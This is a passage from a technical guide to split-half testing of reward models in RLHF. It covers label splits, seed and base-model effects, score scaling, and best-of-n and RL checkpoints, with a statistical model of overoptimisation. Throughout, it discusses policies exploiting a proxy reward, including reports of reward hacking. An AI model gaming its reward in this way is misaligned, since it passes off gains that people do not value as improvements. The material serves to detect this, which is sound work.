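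A team might still prefer an 80:20 split, to keep the train PM close to the one it will use. With natural logarithms, the train PM then loses 0.3 points compared with using all the labels, and the test PM loses 2.4 points. A weaker test PM tends to register less of a real improvement, and the resulting gap looks like overfitting. Equal halves put neither PM at this disadvantage, so an unequal split makes sense mainly when the smaller share still holds tens of thousands of comparisons.

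Even equal halves can differ by chance. For example, one may contain labels from more careful annotators. The team can check for this by swapping the roles, training a second policy against the old test PM and scoring it with the old train PM. This takes another policy run but no new PMs. If one PM's scores are simply s times as spread out as the other's, the gain ratio (the test PM's rise divided by the train PM's rise) will be s times too large in one direction and s times too small in the other. Taking the geometric mean of the two ratios cancels s, whereas overoptimisation still lowers both ratios. After a swap, the team has optimised against both halves, so a final check needs a third, unused portion of labels.

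Repeating the test with new random splits shows how much the result depends on which labels went into which half. Annotator splits probably need the most repeats, because a few annotators can change the outcome. In the experiments by Geva and colleagues, some comparisons between annotator splits and random splits had standard deviations of around 10 points over repeated runs. Two random train halves of the same dataset share about half their labels, so the spread between splits understates how much the result would vary with newly collected data. If there is only enough compute for two policy runs, swapping is probably the better use of the second, since it needs no new PMs and cancels differences between the two PMs that a new split would only reshuffle.

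## Training the two preference models and putting their scores on one scale

Ideally, the train and test preference models (PMs) would differ only in the labels they learned from. In practice, they also differ in their random seeds and sometimes in the language models they start from, and their raw scores have different zero points and units. Any of these differences can create or hide a gap between the two score curves.

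### How much two models differ when the labels are the same

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models disagree when they learn from the same data. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with new seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. One task used about 22,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and another used people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

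The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out labels. At 3B parameters, for example, accuracy on helpfulness averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they agreed only 39–45% of the time. Models that differed only in fine-tuning agreed 55–70% of the time. Random picks would agree 6% of the time.

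The models also rated each other's picks. Dividing the average rise that another model gave to the best of 16 by the rise that the picking model gave it yields a gain ratio, just as in a split-half test:

| Task | Model size | Scorer shares the pretraining seed | Scorer has a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 220M | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 770M | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness | 3B | 0.89 | 0.81 |
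| Summaries | 220M | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Summaries | 770M | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 3B | 0.89 | 0.76 |

So 19–25% of the apparent gain disappeared when the scorer had a different pretraining seed, even though it was trained on the same labels. Best-of-16 is also mild optimisation, at most about 1.8 nats of KL. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation policies with reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of sampled summaries diverged further during training, especially with a light KL penalty.

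These are small models from 2023, but later work reports similar results. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring layers on top of one frozen 2B model from Google's Gemma family, using the same set of about 50,000 comparisons for each. The variance of the ten scores for a single response was typically above 3. The score difference between preferred and rejected responses also varied a lot across the ten, so their scores differed by more than a constant offset. The scores may also have been scaled differently, so the variances don't show how much the ten disagreed about which response was better.

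### Separating seed effects from label effects

A split-half gap therefore includes at least quirks from the labels in the train half and quirks from the seed. To separate them, the team trains a control PM on the train half with a new fine-tuning seed, never optimises against it, and uses it to score the policy alongside the test PM. This requires one more PM but no extra policy run.

Adding a second test PM with a different base model (the pretrained language model that a PM starts from) separates a third cause. With made-up numbers, and all scores already on one scale, the result might look like this:

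| Scorer | Labels | Base model | Rise in score | Likely cause of the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train PM | Train half | A | 2.0 | |
| Control PM | Train half | A | 1.8 | Fine-tuning seed |
| Test PM | Test half | A | 1.5 | Labels |
| Second test PM | Test half | B | 1.2 | Base model |

If the team compared only the first and third rows, it would see a gap of 0.5 and might attribute all of it to the labels, even though 0.2 of it appears when the labels don't change. Each row is a single draw, so it is worth training two or three control PMs before relying on a difference as small as 0.2.

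The seed's share of the gap is a real problem, because the policy earned those points from quirks of one training run that people are unlikely to value. Knowing whether the gap comes from the seed or the labels mostly helps in choosing a remedy. Averaging several PMs directly addresses seed quirks, while a large label effect is a reason to collect more comparisons.

### Same base model or a different one

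Both PMs in the 2022 experiment started from language models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues criticise this because it limits how much the two PMs can differ, so the experiment may have understated the problem. Their own results give some idea of how much. In best-of-16, the gap measured with a scorer that shared the picking model's pretraining seed was only 27–59% of the gap measured with a scorer that had a different seed. This share rose with model size on both tasks, so a common base may hide less in larger models, but the largest model compared was 3B.

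Switching to another model family changes more than switching seeds does. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports on reward models trained from Meta's Llama and from Gemma on identical data with identical settings. Each model scored every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then persisted.

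The Llama and Gemma models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to become close, and the same number did not close the gap between either of them and models based on Alibaba's Qwen. This matters for a split-half test because a model trained on half the labels keeps more of its base model's biases. The 2022 experiment's 140,000 comparisons would exceed that threshold, but each half of 70,000 would fall below it. One-word answers are a narrow measure, and the threshold surely depends on the models and the data, but it is plausible that base-model biases persist more when there are fewer labels.

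If the policy drifts towards the values of the train PM's base model, a test PM with the same base will tend to score the resulting outputs highly, while one with a different base may not. The drift doesn't come from the preference labels, so the score from the test PM with a different base is more useful.

A different base model may, however, make the test PM less accurate. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that changing only the base model markedly changed the reward model's performance. A weaker test PM can make a real improvement look like overoptimisation, so the team should compare the candidates' accuracy on held-out labels and pick a base whose accuracy is close to the train PM's.

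It also helps if the test PM and the policy have different base models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do, and the effect remained after they separated the models by training data. A constant bias cancels out when the team measures gains from the initial policy, but not if training makes the policy's responses more or less typical of that family.

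The train PM should copy the PM that the team means to use. For testing, it is probably best to train two PMs, one from the same base model as the train PM and one from a different base model. A team that can train only one test PM should use a different base model if it mainly wants to catch problems, or the same base model plus a control if it wants to know how much the labels contribute.

### Size and number of test models

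The test PM should be at least as large as the train PM. Larger PMs usually predict choices better, and because the test PM only has to score responses, the extra size adds little compute compared with policy training. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 model as their evaluator. It predicted 79.5% of held-out choices between summaries, compared with an average of 71.4% for the 3B models. On helpfulness, it was only about 2 points ahead.

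The evaluator detected severe overoptimisation in policies trained against 220M helpfulness models. When the researchers lowered the KL coefficient λ from 0.1 to 0.025, which let the policies move further, the evaluator's average score for them fell from 1.43 to −0.35. But the evaluator had trained on the same labels as the helpfulness models, and a large language model that had not trained on those labels found more reward hacking. A split-half test avoids part of this problem by giving the test PM its own labels. Training a larger test PM on all the data would remove that benefit.

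Several test PMs with different seeds are better than one, mainly because the range of their scores shows how much to trust a small gap. The team needs to put each PM's scores on the common scale before averaging them. Averaged scores are less spread out than the individual PMs' scores because independent errors partly cancel. If two PMs each have a spread of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, their average has a spread of 0.89, so rescaling it to a spread of 1 would inflate its rise by 12%.

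### Giving both models the same zero

Subtracting each preference model's mean score, as in the 2022 experiment, gives the two models a common zero. The researchers used several thousand held-out samples for this, but warned that unrelated plots may be based on different sets of samples, which makes score levels hard to compare across plots.

The initial policy's own responses are a better reference. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average was zero, so all the curves start at the same point. If the reference responses come from somewhere else, the two PMs may give the initial policy different average scores relative to that reference, and the curves will then differ before any training.

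The sign of a score has the same weakness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that the score for needless refusals changes sign between the two models. This change is informative if zero stands for the same thing in both models, such as the average response of the initial policy. Otherwise, adding a constant to either model's scores could make the change disappear.

### The constant for each prompt

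There is a further ambiguity, which subtracting one overall mean does not remove. Because both responses in a label answer the same prompt, a PM can add any amount C(x) to all responses to prompt x without changing its training loss:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Suppose the test PM happens to add 1 point on creative prompts and subtract 1 on factual ones. The team scores the initial policy on an even mixture of the two and a later checkpoint on a batch that is 70% creative. The test PM's average rises by 0.4 even if the responses are no better. If the offsets were reversed, the average would fall by 0.4 and create a gap between the two PMs' scores.

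Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts and subtracting the initial policy's average score for each prompt cancels C(x) exactly. Scores logged during training are a poor substitute because they usually come from a fresh batch of prompts at each step.

Eisenstein and colleagues instead dealt with the constant during training, by adding a small penalty to the loss. The penalty is 0.01 times the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. They needed it because they combined models by taking the median or minimum score, which means little if each model adds its own constant to a prompt's scores. The penalty also helps in a split-half test, but the constants can still differ, so using the same prompts is still worthwhile.

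### Giving both models the same unit

The following example shows how much the unit matters. A policy trains against one PM, and two alternative test PMs score it. "Spread" is the standard deviation of scores across the initial policy's responses to the same prompt.

| | Train PM | Test PM 1 | Test PM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the initial policy | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average for the optimised policy | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
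| Rise | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Spread | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Rise divided by spread | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gain ratio before rescaling | | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Gain ratio after rescaling | | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Before rescaling, the scores from test PM 1 seem to show serious overoptimisation and those from test PM 2 seem to confirm the entire gain, but rescaling reverses both conclusions.

The spread of scores should be calculated from several responses to each prompt, after subtracting that prompt's average score. Pooling all the scores without this subtraction would also count differences between prompts. If the per-prompt constant C(x) has a standard deviation of 1 and the spread within prompts is also 1, the pooled spread is √2, or about 1.41. If only the test PM has such constants, using the pooled spread would cut its gain ratio by 29%.

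The spread must also stay fixed at its value for the initial policy. Responses often become more alike during training, and dividing by a shrinking spread would make later gains look larger.

Calibration is another way to set the unit, and it uses labels. For each PM, the team finds the number c that makes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (r(A) − r(B))))

fit held-out choices best, and multiplies all that PM's scores by c. If responses with a 2-point lead win 73% of the time instead of the predicted 88%, c is 0.5. Gao and colleagues calibrated their proxy models in this way after the policy runs had finished, using the gold model's preference probabilities. With a random split, each half of the labels can calibrate the other half's PM, so the team needs no extra data. With an annotator split the two halves reflect different people, and it is safer to calibrate both PMs on one small set that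 neither was trained on.

Calibrated scores have the advantage that a difference of 1 means a 73% win rate for both PMs, at least on responses like the labelled ones. But calibration shrinks a noisy PM's scores, because its score differences predict preferences less reliably. For example, if a PM's noise has half the variance of true quality and both are normally distributed, its calibrated scores will reflect only about two-thirds of a real improvement that another PM selected. The gain ratio then starts near 0.67 even if the train PM's estimate of the gain is exactly right.

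So with neither method should the team expect the gain ratio to start at 1. They can estimate its starting value from the initial policy by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores, plotting the test PM's scores against the train PM's, and fitting a line. The slope of that line, b, is the estimate. If the scores are jointly normal, best-of-n sampling gives a gain ratio of b for every n. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues fit this well. With different pretraining seeds, the ratio fell by less than 0.04 between best-of-2 and the largest n they tried (32 for helpfulness and 64 for summaries).

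Dividing the gain ratio by b gives a useful check because the units cancel. A result near 1 means the gap is about as large as mild selection would produce, and a falling result means the two PMs' scores agree less on the trained policy's gains than they did on the initial policy's responses.

### Comparing whole distributions

All of these measures rely on averages, which can miss disagreement about a minority of responses. Suppose that, on a common scale, the train PM scores every response at 1, while the test PM scores nine in ten at 1.3 and the rest at −1.7. Both averages are 1, although the test PM scores a tenth of the policy's responses 2.7 points lower than the train PM does.

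Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, propose comparing the full distributions of scores. They first scale each reward model to mean 0 and variance 1, so that two models differing only in zero and unit count as equal. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for telling whether two samples come from the same distribution. It rests on a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

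MMD² = average k within the first model's scores + average k within the second model's scores − 2 × average k between the two

If the distributions match, scores from different models are as similar as scores from the same model, and the result is close to zero.

Wolf and colleagues used the measure to compare 70M-parameter proxy models with a 7B gold model, on 2,000 unseen instructions after every 300 training steps. The discrepancy first fell, then rose once the policy had moved far from its starting point. The rise was fastest in the first of four rounds of training, before the reward model had been trained on labels for responses from an optimised policy. In later rounds the average proxy and gold scores came closer together, yet the discrepancy rose at high KL.

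A team can apply this to a train PM and a test PM. However, if it rescales the scores with a new mean and variance at every checkpoint, it removes the gap in average scores that the split-half test is meant to detect, leaving only differences in the shape of the distributions. Using the initial policy's mean and variance at every checkpoint preserves both kinds of difference.

The MMD also ignores which response received which score. Two PMs that rank the responses in opposite orders can have identical, symmetrical score distributions and therefore a discrepancy of zero. The team can detect this with data it already has, by computing the rank correlation between the two PMs' scores for responses to the same prompt. Standard significance thresholds for the MMD assume independent samples, but the two samples here are not independent because both PMs score the same responses, as Wolf and colleagues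 acknowledge. Without a suitable threshold, the team can use the discrepancy between the control PM and the train PM for comparison, since it shows how much a new seed alone produces.

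## Optimising against one model and scoring with both

Once both preference models (PMs) are on one scale, the team needs a way to optimise against the train PM. Best-of-n sampling is a convenient first test because it requires no further training. Reinforcement learning takes far more compute but optimises much more strongly, and a team that plans to use it will eventually have to test it directly.

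### Best-of-n

The cheap version has four steps:

1. Sample a pool of N responses to each test prompt from the initial policy.
2. Score every response with both PMs.
3. For a given n, take n responses from a prompt's pool, pick the one that the train PM scores highest, and record both PMs' scores for it.
4. Average over prompts, repeat for larger n, and plot the two averages.

At n = 1 there is no selection, so that point gives the initial policy's average. The conventional figure for how far selection moves the policy is

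KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, we rank all possible responses by train PM score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary response has a uniformly random rank u. The best of n has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the density for an ordinary response is 1, this is also the ratio of the two densities. For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

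| n | KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate by the train PM's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the pool is unlikely to contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula overstates the KL at n = 256 by at most 0.13 nats. Long answers easily meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. For "What is the capital of France?", the researchers found the formula loose even at n ≈ 20.

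For such prompts they propose an estimate based on ε, the initial policy's probability of writing the selected response. With q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, it is

q × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/ε)

averaged over selected responses. In their numerical examples it stayed close to the true value. An error in the KL shifts points sideways on the plot but leaves both PMs' scores unchanged, so it matters mainly for comparisons with other runs.

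The last column of the table comes from another of their results. The train PM scores its best of n responses above a fresh response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and the rate is close to this limit when ties are rare. A PM that scored responses at random would also reach 94% at n = 16, so the train PM's win rate doesn't measure quality. The test PM's win rate is more useful because it will be about 50% if the two PMs' scores are unrelated and will match the train PM's if they rank responses identically. It also depends only on the order of scores, so the two PMs don't need a common unit.

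### One pool for every n

Drawing n new responses for every estimate would be wasteful. An appendix to *WebGPT* shows how to reuse one pool by averaging over every possible subset of size n. Sort a prompt's N responses by train PM score, from lowest to highest. The response in position i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

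weight of response i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weighted average of the test PM's scores is an unbiased estimate of the test PM's score for best-of-n, and the same weights work for the train PM.

For example, take a pool of four responses with train PM scores of 0, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, and test PM scores of 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.8:

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest train PM score | Train PM average | Test PM average |
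|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The top response has weight n/N, so when n equals N the estimate uses a single response per prompt and is at its noisiest. With a pool of 256, an estimate effectively averages about 30 responses per prompt at n = 16, but only about three at n = 128. Sampling a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest is therefore worthwhile.

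Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their responses, which makes the curve look smooth even when it is wrong. Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts with replacement and recomputing the curve each time.

In *WebGPT*, the validation model's estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected them to become too optimistic at large enough n. Selection eventually picks responses that both models overrate. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that best-of-n overoptimises at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed.

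### Two published best-of-n tests

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used this test to compare two kinds of preference model. The standard kind was a 3B language model with a scoring layer. For the other kind, a language model rated each response on 13 named features, such as factuality and readability, and a logistic regression combined these ratings with the response's length. Training fitted only the regression's 14 coefficients.

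The researchers trained two PMs of each kind on disjoint sets of 10,000 labels. They then used a 780M-parameter model to generate 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts, selected the best of n responses with one PM, and scored the selected responses with both. They ran the test on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a dataset of preferences between human-written replies to online posts. As n grew, the scores of the two standard PMs diverged more than those of the two feature-based PMs. The result was the same when the PMs swapped roles. This check takes almost no extra computation in a best-of-n test because the same scored responses can be used in both directions. One feature-based version, which used GPT-3.5 for the ratings, was tested only up to n = 16 because of its cost.

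The result is plausible, because a model with 14 coefficients can't fit much noise. In another experiment on HH-RLHF, pairs of feature-based PMs agreed consistently with about 500 labels or more, while standard PMs agreed poorly, especially with little data. But both feature-based PMs used ratings from the same language model, so any mistake in those ratings would affect both and produce no gap between their scores. Go and colleagues also scaled each PM by its pooled variance over the training data, which makes the gap look smaller for any PM whose scores vary more between prompts.

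Some evidence suggests that the gap reflected real quality. On HH-RLHF, the language model Claude 2 preferred the standard PM's best-of-16 picks to random responses from the same pool 59% of the time, compared with 74% for the feature-based PM built on the same 3B model. On SHP, the two rates were nearly equal, at 56% and 58%.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with features that a language model proposed. They compared linear PMs using 5, 14 or 50 of these features with PMs using the earlier hand-written set, and computed confidence intervals by resampling the prompts 500 times. On HH-RLHF they found little overfitting, and only at higher n. On SHP a clear gap appeared at about four responses, or 0.64 nats, and persisted.

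Bravansky and colleagues attribute the SHP gap to noisy preference pairs, which let PMs with more features fit chance patterns. The most robust PM on SHP used only five features. Going from 14 to 50 features raised accuracy on SHP from 65.8% to 67.9%, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the PM's picks only 55% of the time, down from 68.5%. Another possible cause is that SHP's labels are for human-written replies, while the test used responses from a small language model, so both PMs were scoring text unlike their training data. The study tested only feature-based PMs, so its mild result on HH-RLHF is weak evidence about standard ones.

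### Reinforcement learning with saved checkpoints

In the full version, the team trains a policy against the train PM and saves checkpoints, starting with the initial policy. Each checkpoint answers the same test prompts, which the policy never trained on, with the same sampling settings, and both PMs score the responses.

Evenly spaced checkpoints usually work well. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so √KL grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The team can estimate each checkpoint's KL from the responses it already has by averaging how much their log-probabilities have risen. A single response can give a negative value, but a negative average means the sample is too small.

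The test run should use the same KL coefficient as the planned run. Gao and colleagues found in simulation that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on other training settings.

The test run should also last at least as long as the planned run, and preferably longer. In the 2022 experiment, the scores diverged only after about 150,000 samples, so a run of 100,000 would not have shown the problem.

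### Why a clean best-of-n result is not enough

Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the initial policy. It can make a response at most n times as likely, so at n = 256 the test almost never reaches responses that the initial policy would produce once in a billion attempts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each step starts from the policy that the previous steps produced.

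Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000, which reached a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the initial policy. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt, whereas reinforcement learning can reach tens of nats.

A policy at 20 nats has not necessarily exploited its train PM twice as much as one at 10. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

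The rise in the train PM's score is a better common axis. In the simulation, the two methods' gold scores looked more alike when plotted against it, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap and peaked higher. If the initial policy's scores are roughly normal, best-of-256 raises the train PM's average by about 2.8 standard deviations. A clean best-of-256 result is mildly reassuring about reinforcement learning only up to that score.

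The reward model's training data can also favour best-of-n over reinforcement learning. In *WebGPT*, both methods used the same reward model, but people preferred best-of-64 answers to the initial model's 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learned model's answers only 58% of the time. One possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that most of the reward model's labels were for answers from the initial and best-of-n policies, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning.

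A bad best-of-n result is more informative than a good one. If the gap between the two models' scores already widens by n = 16, the team should look for the cause before starting a reinforcement learning run.

### Methods without a train PM

Some methods, most famously direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the initial policy. These methods still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Summary quality, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL increased. Under loose KL constraints, the 6.9B models often peaked a quarter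 of the way through a single pass over the data. The 1B models started to overoptimise almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation.

DPO does define an implicit reward for each response:

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the initial policy)

where β sets the strength of the KL constraint. It may seem natural to use this as the train PM's score. But averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence by definition, so the average implicit reward is simply β × KL. It rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, whether or not the responses improve. Its accuracy on labelled pairs doesn't help either. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between that accuracy and quality among models of the same size.

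A workable alternative is to fit the policy to the train half, train an ordinary PM on each half, and score the checkpoints with both. The PM from the train half replaces the missing train PM. Because the policy never trained against it, it serves much the same purpose as the control PM described earlier. The gap between their scores will measure what the policy gained from those particular labels, but not what it gained from one PM's random seed. This gap will probably be smaller than in a reinforcement learning run, so the team shouldn't compare the two directly. The team should also save several checkpoints within the first quarter of the first pass, or it may miss the peak.

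### What to log

For every checkpoint, or every n, the team should keep:

- each PM's score for every response, since averages alone don't allow later rescaling or resampling by prompt
- the KL divergence and how the team estimated it
- response length in tokens, and the share of responses that hit the length limit
- the responses themselves, with the prompts and sampling settings.

Response length is worth plotting separately because it is easy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1B models than in the larger ones. But overoptimisation persisted when they added a penalty for long responses, so steady length doesn't rule it out.

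Someone should read responses to the same few dozen prompts at every checkpoint, along with the responses on which the PMs disagree most. The responses that gained most on both PMs are also worth reading, because a mistake that the PMs share will not appear in the gap between their scores. Ratings of named features can help direct this reading. When Go and colleagues tracked such ratings as n increased, those for detail and attention to context rose more than those for readability, which showed which features selection was favouring.

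## Telling generalisation from overfitting in the two curves

The test PM's score will usually rise less than the train PM's, even while the policy is getting better, because optimisation favours responses that the train PM happens to overrate, and the test PM doesn't overrate all of them. To recognise overfitting, a team needs to know how large a gap ordinary selection would produce, which a simple statistical model can estimate.

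### The parts of a score

Take the initial policy's responses to one prompt, and measure everything as a deviation from that prompt's average. Suppose each PM's score is a sum:

train score = q + s + e₁

test score = q + s + e₂

Here q is the response's true quality and s is the error that both PMs share. The independent errors, e₁ and e₂, come from the particular labels and seed used to train each PM. We assume that all four quantities are normally distributed and mutually independent, and that e₁ and e₂ have the same variance, var(e).

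When two variables are jointly normal, the average of the first at a given value of the second follows a straight line. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the second. The two scores have only q and s in common, so responses with a train score of t have an average test score of ρt, where

ρ = (var(q) + var(s)) / (var(q) + var(s) + var(e))

Because the two PMs' scores have the same variance, ρ is both their correlation and the slope b described earlier.

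Best-of-n selects responses by train score alone. This changes how often each value of t occurs but not the line relating t to the expected test score, so for any n the test PM's average rises by ρ times the train PM's rise. The same is true of an idealised policy that reweights responses purely by train score. True quality rises by a smaller fraction of the train PM's rise, equal to var(q) divided by the total variance.

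Animal breeders use the same relation, which they call the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 litres more than average, and 30% of the variation in yield is heritable, the next generation should give about 3 litres more.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of prediction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, they picked the rewrite that scored best on a small set of questions, then measured how much of its lead over the others remained on separate questions. Across nine settings, the formula based on a normal distribution predicted the remaining share with an average error of 0.064. It tended to overestimate the share when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because such outliers don't fit that distribution. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error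 to 0.034.

The prediction for quality assumes that quality and shared error are independent, but the prediction for the test PM depends only on their sum, so it holds either way. If both PMs tend to overrate poor responses, quality rises by less than its share of the variance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that, with normal distributions, selecting on a proxy still improves the goal as long as the goal varies more than the proxy's error, even if the goal and the error are correlated.

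### The formula for a noisy proxy

Both fractions are cases of the formula by Gao and colleagues for selecting on a noisy score. To state it in general form, let X be the quantity of interest and let the proxy be X + Z, where Z is independent noise. With both normal, the average of X among responses with proxy score x is

E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × var(X) / (var(X) + var(Z))

where E[·] is the average over the initial policy's responses. The formula is exact for normal noise and approximately right for any noise that stays within narrow limits.

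A split-half test applies the formula twice, each time dividing the train preference model's (PM's) score into X and Z. The formula gives the rise in the test PM's score when X is quality plus the error the two PMs share, and Z is the train PM's independent error. It gives the rise in quality when X is quality alone and Z is both kinds of error.

The noisy-proxy formula can't explain why quality eventually falls in Gao and colleagues' simulation. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep applying that rule at lengths where it no longer holds. The formula therefore describes a run while it is going well, and departures from it are the warning sign.

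Wen and colleagues used the same variance ratio as their measure of overoptimisation and calculated the accuracy it implies. If quality makes up 60% of a PM's variance, for instance, the PM should order about 78% of pairs correctly. Their real reward models often departed from the predicted curve. With one gold model, the gold score barely dropped under heavy best-of-n selection, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

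### Best of 16, worked through

Suppose the variance of each PM's score is made up of 0.6 from quality, 0.2 from shared error and 0.2 from independent error. The total is 1, so the correlation between the two PMs' scores is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Choosing the best of 16 samples by the train PM's score raises that score by 1.77 on average, which is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. The test PM's score rises by 0.8 × 1.77, or 1.41, and quality rises by 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06.

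Quality has improved by more than one standard deviation of the scores, so it is not a failure that the test PM's score rises by 0.35 less than the train PM's. But the test PM's score overstates the improvement by a third, because it includes 0.35 points of error that both PMs share.

Changing only how the error divides between shared and independent parts gives quite different gaps for the same improvement:

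| Shared error | Independent error | Correlation | Train gain | Test gain | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.06 |

The pair of preference models with no gap between their curves gives the most misleading test score. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the team has other reasons to think that the two models share little error.

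*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the option that looks best is worthless, even though the model is accurate and calibrated on past data and separate data are set aside for evaluation. Choosing that option moves the decision into a small region where the model has the wrong form, and splitting the data doesn't correct that.

### Reliability and the Spearman–Brown correction

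Psychometricians have long used split halves to measure how consistent a test is. They divide a questionnaire's items into two halves, score each person on both and correlate the results. The correlation r estimates the reliability of one half, meaning the share of its variance that isn't random error. The Spearman–Brown formula then estimates the reliability of the whole questionnaire:

2r / (1 + r)

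The formula follows from averaging. If each half is a stable part plus random error, averaging the two keeps the stable part and cuts the error variance in half.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula in a case where it fits well, because the full-set result is an average of the two halves' results. The study measured how much irrelevant context changed language models' results on each question, using 20 trials with the context and 20 without. When the trials were split at random, the two halves' results had an average correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark, which implies a reliability of 0.84 for the full set of trials.

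For two PMs with a correlation of 0.80, the formula gives 0.89, the expected correlation between their average score and the average score of another pair of PMs trained on fresh labels. This is useful for a team that plans to optimise against the average.

The corrected figure of 0.89 does not apply to a single PM trained on all the labels. That PM still has all the quirks of its one seed, and doubling the labels doesn't have the same effect as averaging two models' scores. The right benchmark for the gain ratio is the uncorrected 0.80, not 0.89, because the policy was optimised against one PM and scored by a different one.

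Researchers also take the square root of reliability to estimate the highest correlation that an error-free measure could reach. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this for survey results, after splitting the respondents at random 1,000 times. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) does the same for workers' ratings of AI. It reports a ceiling of about 0.30 for occupations and warns that this figure depends on the assumptions of classical measurement theory.

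One of those assumptions fails for PMs if the "stable part" is meant to be quality. In the example above, the ceiling for one PM's correlation with quality would be √0.80 (0.89), but the actual correlation is √0.6 (0.77). No reliability coefficient can detect shared error, because that error is perfectly reliable.

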